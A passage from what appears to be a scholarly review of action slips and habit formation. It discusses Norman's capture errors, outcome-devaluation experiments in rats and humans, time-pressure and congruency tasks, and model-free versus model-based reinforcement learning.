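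Other criticisms of the network matter more for capture errors. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* objects that its training was implausible and that it could not account for how people direct their behaviour towards goals. In two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people adapted routine procedures to new circumstances quite readily, and what they did next could depend on more than how often steps had followed one another in the past. These results would be hard to explain with a system that had learned only which step usually comes next.

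Both kinds of model produce everyday slips, so these slips do not settle the dispute. But the models differ on what a capture error is. On Norman's account, a routine for going home overrides the driver's separate intention to buy fish. In a network like Botvinick and Plaut's, the intention would not be a separate item, and the error would occur because the driver's internal record of the trip had blurred until it was closer to that of an ordinary evening's drive.

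Many later models keep activation and noise without depending on either side of this argument. For instance, *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) uses them to reproduce the steps that 300 students skipped or repeated in a task with frequent interruptions.

### How people notice slips

People often catch a slip as it begins. One of Norman's informants stopped just before pouring tea into an open can of tomatoes that stood next to the cup. To stop in time, a person must have some way of monitoring behaviour that is separate from whatever selected the act. Norman argues that people notice a slip only if a monitor compares what they expected with what happened and finds a difference.

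An intention and the movements that carry it out are at very different levels, so Norman proposes many monitors, each checking a different level of the action. In one case, a driver wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but said "window". The passenger was confused, and the driver repeated the request several times without noticing the error. Norman suggests that the driver was checking only whether the word came out clearly, which it did.

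On this account, omissions are hard to notice because a missing act produces no event for a monitor to check. The person can notice the omission only if they still expect the act, and the fading that caused the omission may have removed that expectation too. People can also mistake thinking of an act for doing it. One person thought of asking someone to make more coffee, never asked, and later complained that there was none.

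Low-level monitors can detect little more in a capture error, because once the driver has missed the turn, everything he does next is correct for the route home. Norman and Shallice add that when a schema is selected without any supervisory attention, nothing monitors the result either. The inattention that lets the routine take over therefore also delays discovery of the error. If this is right, people should take longer to notice capture errors than slips such as reaching for the wrong container. The collections cannot show whether they do, because most do not record how people discovered their slips.

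### What the theory rules out

Norman's theory makes testable predictions. Capture should occur where two routines overlap, not in the middle of an unrelated act, and it should favour the more practised or more recently used routine. A reminder should help most just before the point where the routines diverge. When the triggering situation is less clear, a person should need a more strongly activated intention to act correctly. Norman suggested this trade-off as an obvious place to test the theory, and thought capture errors would be among the easiest slips to produce in a laboratory.

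The theory is much less useful for explaining a single slip after it has happened. Nobody can measure the activation of a driver's turn-off schema, so we infer that it was low if he drives straight home and high if he buys the fish. Norman and Shallice allow even more explanations by suggesting that a hidden wish could add activation, so that James's diner may have gone to bed partly because he did not want to go to the dinner.

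In one of Norman's cases, a man standing outside a room decided to telephone the department secretary to tell her its number, and dialled the room number instead of hers. He knew her number very well, because it had been his own for four years. The weaker response replaced the stronger one, which is the opposite of a capture error. Norman classes it as a data-driven slip, in which something in the surroundings activates a schema. That is reasonable, but with both categories the theory can explain a slip either toward the stronger habit or away from it. It can predict which will happen only if someone measures the strength of the habit and the clarity of the cue beforehand.

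Philosophers have disputed whether schemas add anything to saying that a person acted out of habit. In *Oops! I Did it Again*, Mylopoulos (2021) argues that they do, replying to Santiago Amaya, who treats habits as dispositions to carry out intentions in ways that have worked before. She points out that a slip usually follows part of the intention. A person pours orange juice on their cereal because they meant to pour something into the bowl. In her view, a schema explains this because it stores the general form of the action and leaves details such as the object to be filled in, so a person whose attention fails can pick up the wrong carton. She attributes omissions, repetitions and habit intrusions to a different failure, that of not keeping the task in mind. This improves on a general appeal to absent-mindedness because researchers can measure the two kinds of attention separately from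 the slips.

The theory also does not settle whether the driver's route home is a habit in the strict sense. In Norman and Shallice's account, motivation influences activation, but only slowly, through the person's long-term goals.

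## Experiments on whether habits ignore the current value of a goal

When a driver arrives home without the fish, we can't tell whether he would have taken the route regardless of where it led. Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test this for actions learned in a laboratory, and they began with rats.

### Adams's rats

Christopher Adams reported the classic experiment in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, giving some moderate training and others much more. He then paired the sucrose with illness so that the rats no longer wanted it. When he let them press the lever again, it delivered nothing. The moderately trained rats pressed less than rats that had not learned to avoid sucrose, but the extensively trained rats kept pressing.

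De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain the reasoning in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. If spoiling the sucrose directly makes a rat press less, the rat must know that pressing brings sucrose and must judge sucrose by what it wants now. If the rat keeps pressing, the usual explanation is that the sight of the lever and the chamber triggers the press. Sucrose strengthened the link between that sight and the press during training, but the link holds no information about sucrose, so spoiling the sucrose does not weaken it.

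The lever must not deliver pellets during the test. If it did, each press would produce food the rat now dislikes, and the rat could learn from this to stop pressing, so even a pure habit would soon fade. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier. Because any animal eventually stops pressing when no food comes, experimenters keep the test short and compare responses for the devalued reward with responses for one that is still valued.

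Continued pressing is ambiguous, however, because the rat may have a strong habit or may be bad at using what it knows about sucrose. Researchers can damage one brain region at a time in rats, and this work indicates that separate systems support habitual and goal-directed control. The ambiguity has been much harder to remove in people.

Long training does not always produce a habit in rats. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in which rats trained with a choice between two responses remained goal-directed however long the training lasted. Nebe and colleagues also note recent conflicting findings in animals.

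### Snacks in a brain scanner

In human studies, experimenters usually make a reward less desirable by letting people eat too much of it. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, trained 32 hungry volunteers inside a brain scanner. An abstract image showed them which button to press, and they could press it as often as they liked. One image was paired with chocolate sweets and another with corn chips. Each second there was a one-in-ten chance that a snack became available, and the next press collected it. Pressing faster therefore earned little extra. The researchers chose this schedule because rats form habits sooner under it than when the reward depends on the number of presses.

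One group practiced for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other for four sessions on each of three days, six times as much. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for three minutes, during which no snacks appeared.

The one-day group pressed the button for the snack they were sick of less often, while the three-day group pressed it about as much as the other button. Both groups had gone off the snack to the same degree, so differences in appetite for it do not explain the result. In the three-day group, part of the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain, also responded more strongly to the images as training went on. That part corresponds roughly to the area that supports habits in rats.

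For years this was the only experiment in which more practice made people less sensitive to the value of an outcome. It was small, with 16 people in one group and 15 in the other after one exclusion. De Wit and colleagues later learned from Tricomi that participants were told on their first day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more snacks. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later, so some of the difference might come from how recently each group had heard the instruction.

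### The slips-of-action task

Having people eat a food until they are full devalues it, but this works only once per person and leaves people free to press or not. In the slips-of-action task, people know which responses will lose them points and must decide quickly. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, introduce the task with the example of someone who sets out for a new office, becomes distracted and drives to the old one.

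In their version, a picture of fruit on the outside of a box tells the player whether the left or right key will open it. A different fruit inside earns points. Players completed 144 training trials, 24 with each of six boxes, and had two seconds to respond on each trial. By the last block, median accuracy was 100%.

At the start of each test block, the screen showed the six fruits from inside the boxes, with two crossed out. Players now lost a point if they opened a box with a crossed-out fruit. They had to pick out the two crossed-out fruits before they could start. Boxes then appeared for 1.5 seconds each, and players had to press the usual key for the good ones and do nothing for the bad ones. They received no feedback, so they could not learn from their errors. On 72 of the 216 test trials, the right response was to do nothing.

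The 23 people in the analysis made a median of five slips out of a possible 72, or 7%. Everyone made at least one. The worst performer made 47, which is close to pressing indiscriminately.

When players met a box they should leave alone, they had more activity in several frontal regions, some of which other studies have linked to detecting and resolving conflict between responses. Players who did better in the test had shown more activity during training in the caudate nucleus and parts of the prefrontal cortex, which are associated with goal-directed control. Watson and colleagues also compared slips with correct presses in the 16 people who had made at least four slips. The premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, was more active during slips, as they had expected for habitual responses. They had also expected more activity in the posterior putamen, the region from the snack experiment,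 but did not find it.

The timing of the slips also doesn't fit the example of driving to the old office very well. Watson and colleagues propose that a fast link between cue and response can trigger the response before the person has had time to consider the outcome. But players took longer over slips than over correct presses for good fruit. A slow wrong press could come from a habit the player was trying to stop, or from difficulty remembering which fruit was in the box.

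The task is more like trying to leave out one step of a familiar sequence than like driving a new route, because the player intends to do nothing rather than make a different turn. Players also get little practice, with 24 trials per cue compared with a commuter's hundreds of journeys.

### Five failures to train a habit

If practice builds habits, people should make more of these errors after more practice. De Wit and colleagues tested this in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, using four kinds of task. In two of the experiments, people pressed a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock or noise, and the experimenter then visibly disconnected the electrode or removed the earpiece on one side. A third used the slips-of-action task with pictures of coins. The last two, in New York and Amsterdam, repeated the snack experiment outside a scanner.

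| Task | People | Practice compared | How often chance alone would give so large an effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 19% |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 6% |
| Slips of action | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 21% |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | more than 30% |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | more than 30% |

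The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice, but its results do not look like a habit strengthening with practice. People who had 96 trials were, if anything, more sensitive to the change than those who had 48, and they did not differ reliably from those who had four. In the slips-of-action task and both snack experiments, the results were about four times as likely if practice made no difference to sensitivity as if it did.

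The tests could detect goal-directed behaviour. When the experimenter disconnected a shock, responses to its cue fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the cue to a shock that was still live. But in every experiment, some people went on responding for the worthless outcome, and they did so most in the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues could not change the amount of this responding by changing the amount of practice.

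The researchers who repeated the experiment acknowledge that longer training might have produced a habit. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Their own training lasted only three days, though that was enough in the original experiment. Their calculations suggested that 16 people in total would be enough to detect an effect as large as the original one, and their two repetitions had 64 and 51.

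### Four laboratories and 306 people

In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), including Tricomi and Balleine, repeated the snack experiment on a larger scale. Four laboratories, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, registered their plan before collecting data and analysed data from 306 people in five samples. More practice did not make people significantly less sensitive to devaluation in any sample.

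On average, people in every sample pressed less for the snack they had eaten too much of. But when Pool and colleagues looked at individuals, they found two groups, 94 people who had adjusted their pressing and 212 who had hardly changed it. The second group included 68% of the people with short training and 71% of those with long training. They suggest that the task may produce habits so quickly that most people already have one after 16 minutes, in which case further practice would add nothing.

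Pool and colleagues also explored whether stress mattered, using questionnaires from 199 participants. Among people with little anxiety, worry and discontent, those who trained briefly adjusted to the devaluation and those who trained for longer did not, as in the original experiment. Among people with more of these feelings, even those who trained briefly did not adjust. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they had no questionnaires from the Sydney sample. In one Pasadena sample, participants received the questionnaires a month later and only about half returned them. The link also does not show that stress caused the failure to adjust, which for now is only a reasonable idea to test in a new experiment.

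The finding suggests why the original study might have succeeded where others failed. De Wit and colleagues had wondered whether a noisy, stressful scanner made habits form faster. Pool and colleagues point to evidence that people who volunteer for scanner studies are less anxious than other volunteers, and in their data only the less anxious changed with practice. The first explanation relies on participants being stressed, whereas the second relies on them being calm. One Pasadena sample lay on their backs, listened to recorded scanner noise and kept as still as possible, but still showed no effect of practice. This result counts against noise and discomfort as the explanation, but it is little evidence about who volunteers for a real scanner.

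### Money, telephones and rewards that depend on waiting

Later experimenters have changed the reward, the setting and the test. *Habits Need Time*, a preprint, reports a preregistered version of the snack task that paid money instead of food. An experimenter can make money worthless more cleanly than food, and people who have earned food in front of an experimenter may feel some social pressure about eating it. Most people in the money version adjusted when the reward lost its value, and longer training again made no difference.

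The preprint also reports a reanalysis of earlier data, in which the people who behaved most habitually in every study were those whose liking for the food had fallen least. This fits Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' argument that many apparently habitual people still want the reward. Pool and colleagues had checked that liking fell at every site, but average liking can fall steeply while some people's liking barely changes. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the idea that most people acquire a habit in 16 minutes. It does not show that habits appear later, since the longer training did not produce them either.

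*Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* moved training from the laboratory to a button-pressing game on people's phones to make practice more natural. Across five pilot experiments with a total of 177 people, those who trained for longer became better at playing while doing something else, a sign of automaticity. Neither a devaluation test nor a test of flexibility gave conclusive evidence of a habit, but with 27 to 43 people in each pilot, the tests could easily have missed a small effect. Even so, people can apparently learn to do something with less attention and still stop doing it when its outcome is no longer valuable.

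Molinero and colleagues instead used a form of contingency degradation in which responding prevents the reward. In three preregistered experiments, people trained for three days on two cues, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. If practice had turned the response into a habit, people should have found it harder to withhold it for the more frequent cue, but they did not.

### The case for hidden habits

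One explanation for all these failures is that people do form habits in the laboratory but keep them under control. A volunteer in a quiet room, with one simple task and fresh instructions, has little to think about except the outcome, so a habit might never affect their responses.

De Wit and colleagues support this view with an earlier experiment on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After three trials per cue, patients avoided shocks just as healthy volunteers did. After another 30 trials per cue, patients responded more often than the volunteers to avoid a shock that had been disconnected. Practice may have built the same habit in both groups, with only the healthy volunteers able to override it.

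A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe produced similar results. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the strength of their habit made no such difference in a meeting room. The experiment resembles a devaluation test of a habit that took years to form, and the difference between the rooms suggests that the familiar surroundings prompted the eating. However, the experimenters could not assign people to have the habit, and someone absorbed in a film may not notice that popcorn is stale.

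The objection is that weak goal-directed control can explain the patients' errors without any hidden habit. In another study of the disorder, patients who made more errors in the slips-of-action task knew less about which response earned which outcome. If strong habits were to blame, errors should also have depended on how well patients had learned which key went with which cue, but they did not. Brain imaging of the shock task linked the patients' excess responses to the caudate, which is associated with goal-directed control, and found no difference in the putamen. However, poor control alone does not obviously explain why the patients did as well as everyone else after three trials and worse after thirty more.

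Proponents of hidden habits can also explain away almost any null result unless they say beforehand what would reveal a habit. Occupying people's attention might do so. *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* tested this by giving people a memory load during a similar task. The task also included cues that people had learned to ignore and now had to respond to, so a general urge to press could not explain errors in both directions. But a memory load might also make people forget which outcomes had changed and act on the old values, which would produce errors that look the same as habits. Forcing people to respond very quickly might also reveal habits, and experiments that remap practised responses under time pressure have produced clearer effects.

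### The case that the test misleads

Much responding that looks habitual may have more ordinary causes. Some people do not understand the task. Watson and colleagues excluded two participants who had pressed for every fruit, and de Wit and colleagues identified six out of 43 who seemed not to have followed the instructions of their slips-of-action test. Others may understand the task but keep pressing because they have no reason to stop. Pool and colleagues point out that pressing a button takes almost no effort, and their participants may have known that nobody could make them eat the snacks they earned.

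The Amsterdam snack experiment gives this explanation some support. After the ordinary test, the same people chose the snack they still wanted to work for and were told to press only for that one. Each image now appeared for 0.8 seconds. In 27 trials with the unwanted snack, they pressed fewer than three times on average, whether they had trained for one day or three. So with clear instructions, most of them could respond correctly even under time pressure.

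Misunderstanding cannot explain every slip. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, players slipped even though they had to identify the bad fruits before each block, and nearly all of them could say afterwards which box held which fruit and which key opened it. But each block lasted about two minutes, so a player who knew the bad fruits at the start could have lost track of them by the end, which would be a failure of memory or attention.

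An error caused by inattention can still be an action slip, though. Reason and Norman both regarded inattention as the usual condition for capture. Someone who briefly forgets that pears are now worthless and presses the practised key has made a slip in their sense, whether or not the response would pass a strict test of habit. As with the diaries, the question is whether practice makes the response more likely than inattention alone would. If it does, wrong presses should outnumber wrong failures to press. The Amsterdam averages do not show this. Out of 27 trials of each kind, people wrongly pressed about 2.6 times and wrongly failed to press about 4.6 times, though some of the missing presses were probably just too slow.

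Nebe and colleagues compared tests of habit by giving people six tasks, with four or five days of training on most of them. One task, which they designed, separated how often people chose an option from how much reward it gave. In another, nobody received any reward. Choosing something more often in training made choices more habitual later, but this effect was largely unrelated to whether people ignored a change in an outcome's value. The laboratory measures were not consistent with one another, and none was related to the habits people reported in everyday life. De Wit and colleagues note that two earlier studies also found that model-free learning, in which people repeat actions that were rewarded before, did not predict how they responded to devaluation.

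If these results hold, outcome devaluation measures only one of several things that people call habit, and perhaps not the one that matters most for slips. Repetition alone could strengthen a routine, as the strong-but-wrong pattern requires, even in someone who would readily abandon it on noticing that it no longer served a purpose.

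## Experiments on practice, time pressure and conflicting cues

People who have pressed a key thousands of times for a reward can usually stop when the reward becomes worthless, and extra practice has rarely made stopping harder. In most of those experiments, though, they had time to think or could simply do nothing. Other researchers have limited the time people have to respond, or made them replace the practised response with a different one.

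### Responding before the new answer is ready

In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues trained people to press a particular key for each of several Phoenician letters. They then changed the correct keys (response remapping), and participants easily learned the new ones. In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long each person had to prepare.

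People pressed the new key when they had plenty of time, but with less than about 600 milliseconds they tended to go back to the old one. People who had practised for 4 or 20 days did so more than people with minimal training. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites several replications of the effect of preparation time.

A person can have a practised response ready but never make it, because with enough time they also prepare the new response and make that one instead. As an invented example, suppose that after long practice someone needs an average of 300 milliseconds to prepare the old response and 450 to prepare the new one, while someone with little practice needs an average of 450 for either. Suppose each time also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds. The table shows the chance of a slip if people press the old key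 whenever only the old response is ready, excluding guesses made when neither is ready.

| Time to prepare | Slips after long practice | Slips after little practice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 5% | 0% |
| 300 ms | 50% | 1% |
| 375 ms | 80% | 9% |
| 450 ms | 50% | 25% |
| 600 ms | 1% | 1% |

When people have 375 milliseconds to respond, practice makes slips more than eight times as likely, but it makes no difference when they have 600 milliseconds.

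If people prepare the old response and then suppress it, their correct responses should be slow. Luque, Molinero and colleagues (2020) looked for this delay in *Measuring habit formation through goal-directed response switching*. Participants learned that one response earned a valuable diamond and another a less valuable one. When the experimenters made the valuable diamond worthless, participants correctly switched to the other response, but they were slower to do so after longer training. The delay may not measure quite the same thing as slips under time pressure. Rafei and colleagues cite a later study in which the two measures did not correlate among people who did both kinds of task.

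### A sequence with missing steps

In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues, 2025), 31 people pressed one of four keys according to where a red dot appeared. The dot's positions followed a repeating sequence of 12, which the experimenters did not mention. In test blocks, every second run through the sequence skipped one position, for a total of 33 gaps per block. Pressing the key for the skipped position counted as an action slip.

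Participants took the first test after 66 runs through the sequence and the last test the next day, after nearly 600. Slips increased by about seven from the first to the second test block on day one, and by about four on day two. All but two participants made reliably more slips in the last test than in the first. Practice made them worse at departing from the usual sequence, though it reduced their errors when the sequence ran normally.

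The experiment does not isolate the effect of practice, however. Median response times in the test blocks fell from 343 to 251 milliseconds, and the program shortened the time allowed whenever someone made three correct responses in a row. In every test block, faster people slipped more (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Extra slips could come from a stronger routine, less time to look at the dot, or both.

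Participants may also have chosen to move early to the expected key, since only one trial in 23 followed a gap and the guess would nearly always be right. The slips still fit James's chain, in which one movement sets off the next, but they don't show that participants were unable to wait for the dot.

### Counting slips in both directions

The diaries could not show whether people slip towards a practised routine more often than away from it. Oh and Collins, in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, tested this by giving people equal opportunities for both. Participants steered a figure through a maze with four arms. In two of the arms, the correct keys depended on whether the figure had started orange or blue. The figure then turned black, so participants had to remember its original colour when they reached those arms. The task resembles Norman's drive to the fish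 shop, where nothing at the junction shows the purpose of the trip.

One group practised the orange rules for 200 trials and another for 600. Everyone then learned the blue rules in at most 100 trials and took a test that mixed the two colours equally. The group with more practice favoured the orange rules more strongly in responses made between half a second and one second after reaching the arm. This difference had largely disappeared by the end of the three seconds allowed.

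This imbalance came mainly from the orange trials, where people with more practice were significantly less likely to use a blue rule by mistake. They were also somewhat more likely to use an orange rule on a blue trial, the error that corresponds to arriving home without fish. However, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that practice protects a routine from intrusions than that it causes the routine to intrude on other tasks.

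Oh and Collins excluded 70 of 143 participants for careless or uninterpretable responding, including many who pressed keys more or less indiscriminately. They excluded 55% of the less practised group and 41% of the more practised group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than practice.

### The congruency task

In everyday capture errors, the surroundings often suggest the wrong act. Wood, Seabrooke and Mitchell, in *Action Slips in Food Choices*, reproduced this with a joystick and a screen that turned blue or green. During training, pushing the joystick left earned points towards jellybeans when the screen was one colour, and pushing it right earned points towards Pringles when it was the other. In the test, a picture first showed which food was available, and participants had to make the push that had earned it. They had to wait for the screen to change colour before moving,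 but ignore which colour it was. On congruent trials, the colour was the one paired with the intended push in training, and on incongruent trials it was the one paired with the opposite push.

In two experiments, people made more errors on incongruent trials, where a familiar colour did not match the intended push, than on congruent trials, where it did. But in the first experiment, they did no worse on incongruent trials than when the screen turned yellow, a colour that had never been paired with a reward. The familiar colours may therefore have helped people on congruent trials without misleading them on incongruent ones. However, yellow also slowed people's responses, perhaps because it was frustrating or unusual, which made it a poor comparison.

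The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 80%, because those participants might have thought they were supposed to follow the colour. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would also exclude someone who understood the task, got every congruent trial right and slipped on more than 40% of the incongruent ones. The rule excluded 19 of 66 people in the second experiment.

On half the trials in that experiment, participants were also distracted while they waited by a photograph of a famous person, and they had to say aloud how much they liked it. This slowed their responses but did not increase their slips, which is surprising because Reason's diarists mostly slipped while attending to something else. The distraction may have been too mild, as the researchers suggest. It may also have ended too early, since the photograph was shown only during the wait and participants could attend to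 the task again when the colour appeared.

Wood and Mitchell, in *Action Slips*, then compared two groups of 66 participants, one given 24 training trials and the other 240. Both groups made more errors on incongruent trials, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The data were about five times as likely if practice had no influence on the congruency effect as if it had some. Slips were more common when participants had only a short wait between seeing the food and seeing the colour. After 24 trials, the congruency effect appeared only with the short wait.

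A dozen trials with each colour can therefore be enough to draw people towards the wrong push. This does not necessarily conflict with the Phoenician letter results. Participants in the congruency task knew the correct push before the colour appeared and had up to two seconds to respond, so they were probably outside the short period in which extra practice makes a difference. They may also have learned such a simple rule almost completely within 24 trials.

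In another version, Wood and Mitchell showed both foods at the start of each trial, with a cross through the one that was now worthless, and added a leaderboard to make the points matter. Among the 62 people in the analysis, the gap between congruent and incongruent trials was no longer significant (p = .078). This is weak evidence for their conclusion that devaluation eliminated the effect, because the gap was still in the same direction and the data were only about twice as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Either the crosses or the leaderboard could have helped participants keep their goal in mind.

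### Two tests after the same practice

Time pressure might also reveal habits in the devaluation test, where untimed versions had produced little evidence of them. Rafei and colleagues tested this by giving two groups the same six days of training, with 1,440 trials each. Participants guided a character called Sam, who could contact four organisations by phone or bicycle. The correct choice earned points and a picture of either people or a landscape.

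One group of 28 then learned that two organisations had changed their preferred method of contact. The other group, of 29, learned that Sam had become bored with one kind of picture and that they should not respond to the organisations linked to it. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

The group with the new contact methods behaved like the people who learned the Phoenician letters. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 89% of trials with the unchanged organisations but only 64% of trials with the changed ones. There were two possible responses, so every wrong choice for a changed organisation was the old choice. The 11% error rate for the unchanged organisations is a rough estimate of the errors caused by haste alone. With more time, the old responses dropped by up to 28 percentage points.

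The other group showed no such decline. With little time, they correctly withheld their response on about 83% of trials with the unwanted picture, and they pressed slightly more often when they had more time. Two people who had pressed against the instructions accounted for most of that rise. When Rafei and colleagues compared responses to the wanted and unwanted pictures, they found that habit-like responding dropped slightly with more time, but much less than in the first group.

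A person who has no response ready will usually do nothing, which is correct in the devaluation test. The remapping test requires a response, and the old one is ready first. Withholding and replacing a response may also depend on different kinds of practice. Rafei and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and Haith in which long practice made a response harder to withhold only when people had learned it outside the laboratory, such as matching A with 1 and B with 2.

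The devaluation result also depended on how well people knew which picture went with which organisation. Before the test, participants matched them correctly only 79% of the time, down from 93% on the first day. Those who knew the pairings less well responded more habitually, even though everyone had a refresher. After six days of earning points, some people may have forgotten some of the pairings.

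Neither group was compared with people who had little training, so the experiment does not show how much of the slipping was due to practice. It does show that people with identical practice can appear habitual on one test and much less so on another. Norman's missed turn is closer to the remapping test, because the driver has to replace one action with another.

### The wrong key at the front door

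In *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) studied a routine in people's own homes. They gave participants two key covers in different colours, one for the front-door key and one for a similar dummy key on the same ring. After three or six weeks, participants swapped the covers. For four days at the start, at the end and after the swap, they completed a short electronic diary each time they came home, recording, for example, whether they had reached for the correct key, hesitated, picked up the dummy or put it in the lock.

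Over the weeks of use, participants gave less attention to choosing the key. After the swap, they reported that choosing took more time and effort and that they made more mistakes. Linnebank and colleagues conclude that three weeks of practice was enough to produce strong habits, because the swap affected the group with six weeks of practice no more than the group with three.

Alternatively, neither group may have had much practice. The diaries suggest that participants came home about 1.4 times a day, which would be roughly 30 uses of the key in three weeks and 60 in six. People in laboratory experiments often get more practice than that within minutes. Participants also did not make significantly more mistakes after the swap than in the first four days, when the colours were new to them. By that measure, the swap removed the benefit of practice but did not leave them worse off than beginners,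 although choosing the key took more effort than it had at the start.

Participants who were worse at the slips-of-action task did not make more mistakes with their keys (the correlation was close to zero). A person's tendency to slip may therefore vary with the task, or the laboratory task may mostly measure how well people remember which outcomes have changed.

### Habits or outdated goals

Some psychologists argue that slips come from goal-directed behaviour, in which the person pursues another goal or acts on outdated information. In one of their examples, a professor tries to enter his building by a door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. On this view, he still has the goal of using that door. *A goal-directed account of action slips* (Buabang, Köster and colleagues, 2023) attributes slips to reliance on old contingencies, meaning formerly correct beliefs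 about which action brings which result.

*Kicking the habit* (De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with a version of the fruit game. In the confusing part of the game, a box showing a banana might contain a kiwi and open with the left key, while a box showing a kiwi contained a banana and opened with the right key. In earlier experiments, people often kept responding for a fruit on these boxes after it had been made worthless, and the experimenters inferred a habit. De Houwer and colleagues instead told people that the old responses would no longer earn points and that the alternative responses now would. Participants switched readily, even on the confusing boxes. They had apparently been working for points all along and paid little attention to the fruit.

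Wendy Wood, who led the hourly diary studies of everyday habits, replied with two colleagues in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021). They object that nobody can disprove the claim that some goal lies behind every act, because a critic can always suggest another goal. De Houwer has acknowledged this problem. It counts against the general claim, but not against specific proposals, such as the one that people wanted points rather than fruit, which the experimenters tested.

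Wood et al. also analysed response times that De Houwer's report on the three studies had left out. After the rules changed, people responded correctly but more slowly on the confusing boxes than on the others. Wood et al. estimated from a fitted model that the gap was about 200 milliseconds at first and closed over the next 36 trials. They take this as a sign that the old response still came to mind and that people had to suppress it.

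Another plausible cause of the delay is confusion about the fruit. On the confusing boxes, each fruit went with both keys, once as a label and once as a reward. Participants had also practised every kind of box extensively, so the difference between boxes cannot show an effect of practice. Wood et al. accept that this makes the study less than ideal for detecting habits.

Other evidence fits less easily with the goal account, in which people choose their usual behaviours for their results. In one experiment, people who tired themselves by using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks carried out more of their usual behaviours, including ones that worked against their goals. If the goal account were right, tiredness should not have increased helpful and unhelpful behaviours alike. A defender of the account could reply that tired people want to save effort, and that the usual behaviour is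 the easiest.

Testing people under time pressure does not distinguish the two accounts either, because both predict that slips disappear when people have longer. Someone with 400 milliseconds to respond may press the old key because the letter triggers it directly, or because they can retrieve the old rule faster than the new one.

### What practice changes

The experiments suggest that practice has at least three separate effects. It makes people faster, makes the old response available early, and leads them to check less. Each can contribute to a slip, but they do not always occur together.

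Responding faster can increase slips even if the routine grows no stronger, because people have less time to notice that something has changed. This may be part of the reason Grundmann and colleagues' fast participants slipped. When the old response comes to mind early, it can cause a slip, as with the Phoenician letters, or only a delay. In the study where people chose a key, the attention they gave to the choice varied largely independently of the time, effort and mistakes involved, so checking less does not necessarily mean being quicker or making more mistakes.

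These differences affect which experiments are relevant to everyday capture errors. In the remapping task, participants know the new rule and are trying to apply it, so another half second would prevent most slips. Norman's driver has several minutes before the junction but does not check, and he still goes home. Most of the laboratory tasks prompt a check on every trial by presenting a new stimulus and requiring a response.

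All three effects come with skill, so skill can make people more prone to slips when a task changes, such as when experienced pilots move to a different cockpit.

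## Reinforcement-learning models of habits and slips

Norman gave each routine a level of activation but did not provide a rule for how practice sets that level. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning which actions bring reward, has such rules. Researchers who apply it to habits treat a slip as the result of a conflict between two ways of valuing an action.

### Stored values and calculated values

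Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain values actions in both ways. In model-free control, a person or animal keeps one number, Q, for each action in each situation. After trying the action and receiving a reward r, they adjust the number:

Q becomes Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one experience moves Q. If Q is 4, the reward is 10 and α is 0.1, Q rises to 4.6. With repetition, Q settles near the average reward. Q holds no information about what the reward was, so a rat with a high Q for pressing a lever keeps pressing after it has stopped liking sucrose. Q falls only when the rat presses, gets the sucrose and finds it unpleasant.

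In model-based control, the person works out the value of an action when they need it, from what they know about its consequences:

value of an action = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its present worth)

If pressing a lever brings sucrose nine times out of ten and sucrose is worth 10, pressing is worth 9. If sucrose becomes worthless, so does pressing, and the rat can work this out without pressing again. When several steps separate an action from its outcome, the calculation has to follow each possible path and assume the best choice at every later step. This takes time and memory, and errors can build up.

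Daw and colleagues identify model-free control with habits and model-based control with goal-directed action, based partly on studies of brain damage in rats. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each system can apparently control behavior when the other is impaired, which suggests that they run in parallel.

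### Choosing between the two systems

The brain then needs a way to settle disagreements between the systems, a process researchers call arbitration. In the theory, each system also tracks how uncertain its own values are, and the more certain system controls the action. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so a reward that arrives half the time is not uncertain if the animal knows that the chance is exactly half.

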